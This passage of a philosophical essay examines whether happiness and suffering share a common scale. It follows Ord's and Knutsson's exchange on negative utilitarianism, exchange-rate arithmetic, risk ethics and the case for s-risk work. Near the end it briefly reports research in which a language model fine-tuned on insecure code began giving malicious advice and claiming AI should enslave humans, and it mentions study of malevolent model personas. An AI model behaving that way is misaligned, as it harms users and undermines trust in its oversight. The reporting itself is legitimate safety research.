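In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the lack of a common scale for happiness and suffering as a reason to reject weak negative utilitarianism. He asks, "What could it mean for suffering to matter more than happiness?" Happiness and suffering might each have a consistent scale, but he finds it very unclear how both could be on the same one, and without a common scale the view looks incoherent.

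In a reply to Ord first written on 14 June 2016, Knutsson agrees that the difference between the two kinds of utilitarianism isn't obvious, but says this is as much a problem for the traditional kind. Someone who gives a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering the same weight needs to know when the units are equal, just as much as someone who gives them different weights. In the companion essay he makes the same objection to Griffin, who knew of "no plausible form" of the view that suffering matters more. Knutsson thinks Griffin had shown only that it was unclear how the weak form differed from its rival.

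Ord answers this just after the passage Knutsson quotes in the companion essay. He can think of two ways to put happiness and suffering on one scale: by how morally good or bad they are, or by how much they contribute to a person's well-being. He thinks classical utilitarians can use either, but weak negative utilitarians can't use moral value, because a unit of suffering would then by definition matter exactly as much as a unit of happiness, and "they would just be Classical Utilitarians".

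Equal weight has the advantage that a person can secure it by definition, but it then means almost nothing. Someone who thinks that no century of joy makes up for an hour of torture could also define her units by moral value, and she would count as a classical utilitarian alongside people who would readily accept that trade. As in the six-person case, the weak negative utilitarian loses her label but keeps all her judgements, and the classical utilitarian no longer has the empirical test that Tännsjö wanted.

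The other option is well-being. Ord thinks weak negative utilitarianism is coherent in this case but has an absurd consequence. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 well-being units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. Each person ends up 5 units better off. But if happiness is morally only a tenth as important as suffering, the moral value of the change is 10 × 0.1 − 5 = −4 per person, so the outcome is morally worse although it is better for everyone. Woodard calls this objection powerful, though not decisive, because weak negative utilitarianism conflicts with the widely accepted principle that an outcome can't be worse if it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

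An appendix to Knutsson's companion essay draws a distinction that can be used to avoid this consequence. It divides the graph into two steps, from feelings to how well a person's life goes, and from there to the value of the world. Ord's objection applies if suffering gets its extra weight at the second step. If it gets the weight at the first, then 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, now measured as feelings, change a person's well-being by 1 − 5 = −4. The trade is then bad for the person who makes it, so well-being and morality do not conflict.

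Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, gives this answer in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022). He says that Ord overlooked felt intensity as a candidate for the common scale. But Knutsson denies that there is a common scale of felt intensity, so weak negative utilitarians who agree with him can't give this answer. Vinding grants that such a scale is "itself a questionable assumption".

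Knutsson's reply therefore defends against Ord but doesn't restore the view that Ord attacked. The lack of a scale is no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, though it does prevent weak negative utilitarians from stating their position as a formula or telling opponents that they undervalue suffering by some factor.

Benthamite, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to rescue the formula by defining units. One unit of happiness is the state of the happiest brain that can be built from a certain number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the state of the most suffering brain that can be built from the same number. It then makes sense to say that one unit of suffering outweighs one of happiness. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it is hard to see why the number of particles should determine how much happiness equals how much suffering. If the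 worst state that matter can produce is much further from neutral than the best, it would be strange even for a classical utilitarian to want to give the two units equal weight.

### Views that never make the trade

People who hold some suffering-focused views can compare two futures without an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. On strong negative views, which Ord calls absolute, only suffering counts. On what he calls lexical views, happiness also counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, so in practice it only breaks ties. People who hold either view still have to say where suffering begins. If they want to minimise total suffering, they also need a common scale for it, and Knutsson doubts that there is one.

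Lexical threshold views hold that happiness can make up for mild suffering but that no amount of it can make up for the worst. They are only partly exempt, because they still need an exchange rate below the threshold. Ord also objects that holders of such views must accept one of three strange things. Either a suffering can be infinitely worse than one that is barely less intense, or at some point one more pinprick makes things infinitely worse, or there is a tiny amount of value that no amount of happiness could add to the world. Knutsson replies that the boundary could be vague, like the one between bald and not bald, and that a suffering can be worse than any number of lesser harms without being "infinitely" worse. He also describes a version in which the value of happiness has a ceiling of, say, 1 million units, so that happiness could make up for a suffering worth −500,000 but never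 for one worth −2 million. These are units of value, so someone who puts a particular agony at −2 million is already making the kind of judgement that Knutsson describes.

Later suffering-focused writers have mostly used Knutsson's argument defensively. Vinding reverses Ord's question and asks what it would mean for suffering to matter "as much" as happiness. Another essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering cites Knutsson for the point that it isn't obvious what "similarly intense" happiness and suffering would be, then grants the comparison for the sake of argument and uses Mayerfeld's anaesthesia case. When Knutsson and Vinding jointly defined weak negative views, they wrote that on these views reducing suffering is "generally most important", which someone can believe without having a unit for measuring happiness or suffering.

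Vinding's own book, *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), argues for the priority of extreme suffering, and its argument hardly needs units either. He asks the reader to imagine walking past a house where someone is in torment that the reader could relieve at no risk. It would be hard, he writes, to consider anything else more important. A reader who agrees has compared relieving the torment with whatever else she might have done that day, without adding anything up.

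## Comparing futures without a sum, and what follows for s-risk priorities

Even if nobody can add happiness and suffering together, people still have to choose between policies that lead to different futures. They could use an ordinal scale, which is enough to identify who is worst off. Knutsson mentions an ordinal version of utilitarianism by the philosopher Joseph Mendola, under which we should improve the worst-off moment of experience in the world.

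This rule needs no units, but this simple form of it has strange consequences. Suppose one future contains a single moment of the worst agony, and another contains a billion moments of agony that is very slightly less bad. The second is better under this rule. Russell Hardin, who also worked on ordinal utilitarianism, concluded more modestly that such a theory often has "essentially, no implications at all" for policy. Knutsson thinks its answer about the far future or wild animals would seemingly be "not applicable".

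Another option is to compare outcomes as wholes. In 1912 the philosopher Otto Neurath imagined a statesman who can make one group happier only at the expense of another. The statesman could try to picture everyone's pleasure at once, or he could choose the arrangement he prefers without calculating any sums. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart later similarly advised thinking through all the consequences of action A, then all those of action B, and asking which you would prefer "as a benevolent and humane man". Bergström called these "total comparisons" and objected that they don't seem utilitarian at all, since we have no reason to believe that the situation someone prefers is the one with the most happiness.

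Knutsson answers that if amounts of happiness and suffering don't exist, there is no maximum for a preference to get wrong. This answers the charge of inaccuracy, but it doesn't help much when two humane and well-informed people prefer different futures. Knutsson accepts that people who gather information and are consistent could probably still hold a wide range of views. Total comparisons also depend on imagination, and people are bad at imagining large numbers. Somebody who pictures a million people in torment and then two million will probably picture much the same thing both times.

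Arithmetic doesn't have this weakness, and Brian Tomasik uses it while openly making up the numbers. He draws on people's reports of severe suffering, their choices and findings about the brain, then assigns magnitudes that reflect how bad or good he thinks the experiences are. If he assigns −100 to an instance of suffering, his choice of +1, +10 or +100 for a happy experience is partly a value judgement. With ten such happy experiences, the total would be −90, 0 or +900.

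Knutsson sees two advantages in this method. Other people can see the judgements, and the results can surprise the person who made them. Someone who says that one human matters as much as 5,000 ants is committed to caring more about 10,000 burning ants than about one burning human. She then has to either revise the number or accept that conclusion. But Knutsson doesn't think the method is any truer than total comparisons.

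Tomasik also says that his numbers are objective in a way: "Just ask me. My answer will be objectively measurable." A brain scan might show which number he assigns to Ann's suffering, but most philosophers want a fact about Ann rather than about Tomasik. Knutsson suggests calling the resulting position "Brian utilitarianism".

Knutsson ends the essay by asking people who write about net balances to state what they are adding, such as the smallest noticeable steps of pleasure, or else admit something like "I am essentially making up numbers that express my subjective values". An author can do either without accepting any of his arguments about measurement.

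### Which claims need an exchange rate

An invented example shows how much can depend on the numbers. Suppose a future holds 1 billion equally happy lives and 1 million equally bad lives of torment. Let *r* be the exchange rate, here the number of happy lives that make up for one life of torment. If each happy life counts as 1, the balance is

1 billion − *r* × 1 million.

At a rate of 100 the balance is +900 million, and at 10,000 it is −9 billion. It changes sign at 1,000. An empty future has a balance of zero, so this future is better than extinction at a rate of 100 and worse at a rate of 10,000.

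Now compare it with a future that has the same happy lives but 2 million lives of torment:

| Exchange rate | Balance with 1 million tormented | Balance with 2 million tormented | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +900 million | +800 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 0 | −1 billion | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | −9 billion | −19 billion | 10 billion |

The future with fewer tormented lives is better, however much happiness one thinks it takes to make up for torment. People who think no amount is enough would agree. Preventing a given torment is good, other things being equal, whatever one thinks of the balance between happiness and suffering.

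Other things are often not equal, though. If the only way to avoid the extra million lives of torment were to settle space more slowly, and this meant 500 million fewer happy lives, slower settlement would be worth it only if one life of torment outweighed more than 500 happy lives.

The rate also affects priorities. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of reaching the future with 1 million tormented lives, and otherwise goes extinct. One project would raise that chance by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × (1 billion − *r* × 1 million) = 10 million − 10,000*r*. A second project would prevent 2% of the torment if humanity survives, which is worth 0.5 × 20,000*r* = 10,000*r*. The second project is worth more whenever *r* is above 500. Someone with a rate of 700 would think survival better than extinction and still have reason to work on preventing torment.

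A natural reply to Knutsson is that we don't need an exact rate. Suppose every reasonable rate lies between 100 and 10,000 happy lives for each tormented one. A future with a ratio above 10,000 is then good on balance, a future with a ratio below 100 is bad, and only those in between remain undecided. Economists call this partial comparability. It is a good reply for people who already roughly agree on the range, and it fits Knutsson's view that figures can be approximate.

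It is hard to decide which rates are reasonable. If we include people who hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh torment, the range has no upper limit. People with reasonable views could then still agree that some mixed futures are bad on balance, but they could never all agree that a future containing torment is good. If we exclude those who hold that view about torment, we take a side in the dispute about values that using a range was supposed to avoid.

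### The 2019 guidelines

In 2019, the managers of FRI and its parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, wrote guidelines for people who write about reducing suffering. In the 10 September version, which Knutsson quotes, the managers discouraged writers from advocating the view that "the future will likely contain more disvalue than value" and recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead. Knutsson understood the guidelines to be binding for people the two organisations employed or funded, although the managers also meant them for others, including university researchers like him.

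The managers gave two reasons. They thought that people who hold this view together with certain others are "particularly likely to engage in harmful behavior", and that promoting the view would be uncooperative towards people with different values.

In a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (3 July 2019), Beckstead asked for concessions from the other side. He encouraged people who write about the long-term future to acknowledge that it might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to point out when their claims assume that future lives will have positive welfare on average. Where cooperation and truth conflicted, he wanted writers to side with the truth.

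Knutsson saw the guidelines as an attempt to suppress ideas about ethics out of public view. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker where Beckstead worked, awarded the foundation $1,000,000 that July, and Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, but neither answered the question. He added that he didn't mean to accuse anyone at FRI or the foundation of malicious intentions. On 29 July he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, and he is no longer affiliated with either organisation. The foundation later published its guidelines.

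If Knutsson is right about measurement, the pessimistic claim that the managers discouraged is partly a value judgement, and so is the optimistic assumption that Beckstead wanted writers to point out. Beckstead's request is close to Knutsson's own call for clarity. The managers' worry about harmful behaviour doesn't depend on Knutsson being right, because a claim could encourage harm whether it was a fact or a value judgement.

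### Risk without consent

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a conclusion about preventing extinction without estimating any balance. He starts from the ethics of risk, the study of when one person may expose another to danger. In one of his examples, we drive a badly injured person to hospital faster than usual, which slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. This seems right if it will probably spare the passenger chronic pain. Driving that way only to intensify somebody's pleasure would be much harder to justify.

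Knutsson calls the second kind of benefit a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He thinks imposing a risk of great harm is especially problematic when it is done for a pure benefit. It is also worse if the people at risk haven't consented, if somebody else would receive the benefit, or if the person deciding is the one who gains. An old hermit who swims alone despite the danger of drowning does nothing comparable, since he risks only his own life for his own enjoyment.

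Settling space to create vast numbers of happy beings has most of these problematic features. Future beings can't consent, and some of them might suffer more intensely than is possible today. The victims of a terrible future would probably not have existed in a wonderful one, so they wouldn't have had a chance to benefit from it.

Knutsson doesn't regard the absence of new happy beings as a disaster, any more than he regards a lifeless planet as one. But he thinks that people who disagree should still generally limit themselves to measures against extinction that reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least don't increase it. He recommends moral improvement, such as more compassion and caution, and preventing dangerous conflicts. For example, he suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which might discourage future wars.

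This argument requires much less measurement than a claim about the net balance. To recognise a pure benefit, we need a neutral point where bad ends, but no unit of happiness. However, the argument seems to count against having children, since every child runs some risk of extreme suffering without having consented. Knutsson is willing to say that not creating beings is an exceptionally effective way to spare them disaster. Readers who think having children is usually fine must either explain why creating a large future population is different or give up part of his view of risk.

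The conclusion is also stricter than it may sound, because a measure can raise the overall risk of astronomical suffering just by making human survival more likely. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival and, if it survives, a 1% chance of bringing about astronomical suffering, for an overall risk of 0.5%. A measure that raised the chance of survival to 51% and changed nothing else would raise the overall risk to 0.51%. To keep the overall risk at 0.5%, the measure would also have to lower the 1% to about 0.98%. In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel said that disaster shelters and protection against deadly pandemics are roughly measures of the first kind, because they make extinction less likely without changing how the future goes if humans survive.

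Taken strictly, the rule would count against such measures. But Knutsson also says we should treat mass death through extinction like any other involuntary mass death, and pandemics kill people who are alive now. His rule holds only "generally", and he gives no formula for weighing those deaths against a small increase in s-risk.

### Counting victims instead of adding suffering

The phrase "astronomical suffering" suggests an enormous sum, which would be a problem for anyone who doubts that suffering can be summed. As an alternative, Knutsson writes in the 2025 paper that s-risks, understood broadly enough, are "merely very large numbers of personal disasters". A personal disaster is a disaster for one individual, such as a serious illness.

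We could develop this by choosing a benchmark, such as the life of a hen in a battery cage, and counting the beings who are at least that badly off. We would have to judge whether each being is above or below the benchmark, but not by how much. An s-risk would then be a risk of vastly more such beings than have ever lived on Earth. Many such beings have already lived. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

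Counts can also be weighted by probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10¹⁵ victims gives an expected 10¹² victims, so people who aim to reduce "expected suffering" can often express that aim in numbers of beings.

A single count's main weakness is that it treats everyone below the benchmark alike. Using several benchmarks partly fixes this. Suppose future A has 1 million beings in extreme agony and 5 million in milder torment, while future B has 2 million in extreme agony and 5 million in milder torment. B is worse because it has more victims in extreme agony and more overall. But if future C has 500,000 beings in extreme agony and 20 million in milder torment, we can't tell from the counts whether it is worse than A. For that, we would again need a common scale for suffering.

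It can also be unclear what to count. Daniel's talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk opens with a scene from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, refuses to work as a virtual butler. The operator speeds up her time, so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Counting individuals would give her the same weight as someone locked up for an afternoon. Counting hours of experience would be better, but it would require deciding how long an hour is for a mind that runs at a different speed.

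The concept of an s-risk still seems usable despite these problems. If one future has a trillion times as many victims as another at every level of severity, it contains more suffering under any sensible way of assigning numbers. The problems matter more when choosing between two s-risks, for example if one would affect fewer beings but hurt each of them more.

### The case for working on s-risks

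The Center on Long-Term Risk bases its case for s-risk work on three premises: we should try to influence the long-term future, reducing intense suffering should be among our top priorities there, and the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. The third premise involves comparing amounts of suffering, but not happiness. If the worst case had 10²⁰ victims and a typical future had 10¹², turning the worst case into a typical future would spare about 100 million times as many beings as removing all the suffering from a typical one.

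The Center also appeals to moral uncertainty. Most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good, so s-risk reduction may be the safest choice for someone unsure which view is right. This argument doesn't require a net balance either, but it gives stronger support to the claim that preventing s-risks is good than to the claim that it should come first. Daniel made a similar point in 2017 when he rejected the argument that s-risks deserve priority simply because they are the worst risks. Their priority also depends on how likely they are, how easily we can prevent them and how many people already work on them.

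Daniel said that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. In its guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk is more cautious about the worst s-risks, which it says seem much less likely than extinction. It accepts that this limits the value of preventing them for people who expect a future with advanced civilisations to be very good. But it argues that few people work on s-risks, and that preventing a massive increase in suffering may be easier than creating a utopia, which requires many things to go right.

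Some people favour preventing extinction even under moral uncertainty, because survival would give humanity time to work out what matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that humans with typical values may lose control of the future without going extinct, for example to AI systems that then cause enormous suffering. Survivors in such a future couldn't act on whatever they had worked out. How much this weakens the argument for prioritising extinction prevention depends on how likely such futures are.

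The Center on Long-Term Risk's current work is narrower than the list of questions it published in FRI's early years. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two research programmes, both about AI. In one, researchers study the "personas" of language models, or bundles of related character traits, and they recently decided to concentrate on malevolent ones, with traits such as spitefulness and sadism. In earlier work with other researchers, the Center's staff found that training a model to write insecure code could also lead it to give malicious advice and claim that AI should enslave humans. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes malicious personas as an especially concerning failure from an s-risk perspective.

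The other programme concerns "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose two AI systems would otherwise fight over a resource. If both agreed in advance to simulate the fight and divide the resource according to the result, each could get the same share without the destruction. Each side gains by its own standards, so nobody has to weigh one side's happiness against the other's suffering. But the beings who would suffer in such a conflict may not be parties to the bargain, and they benefit only if the agreement also removes the harm to them.
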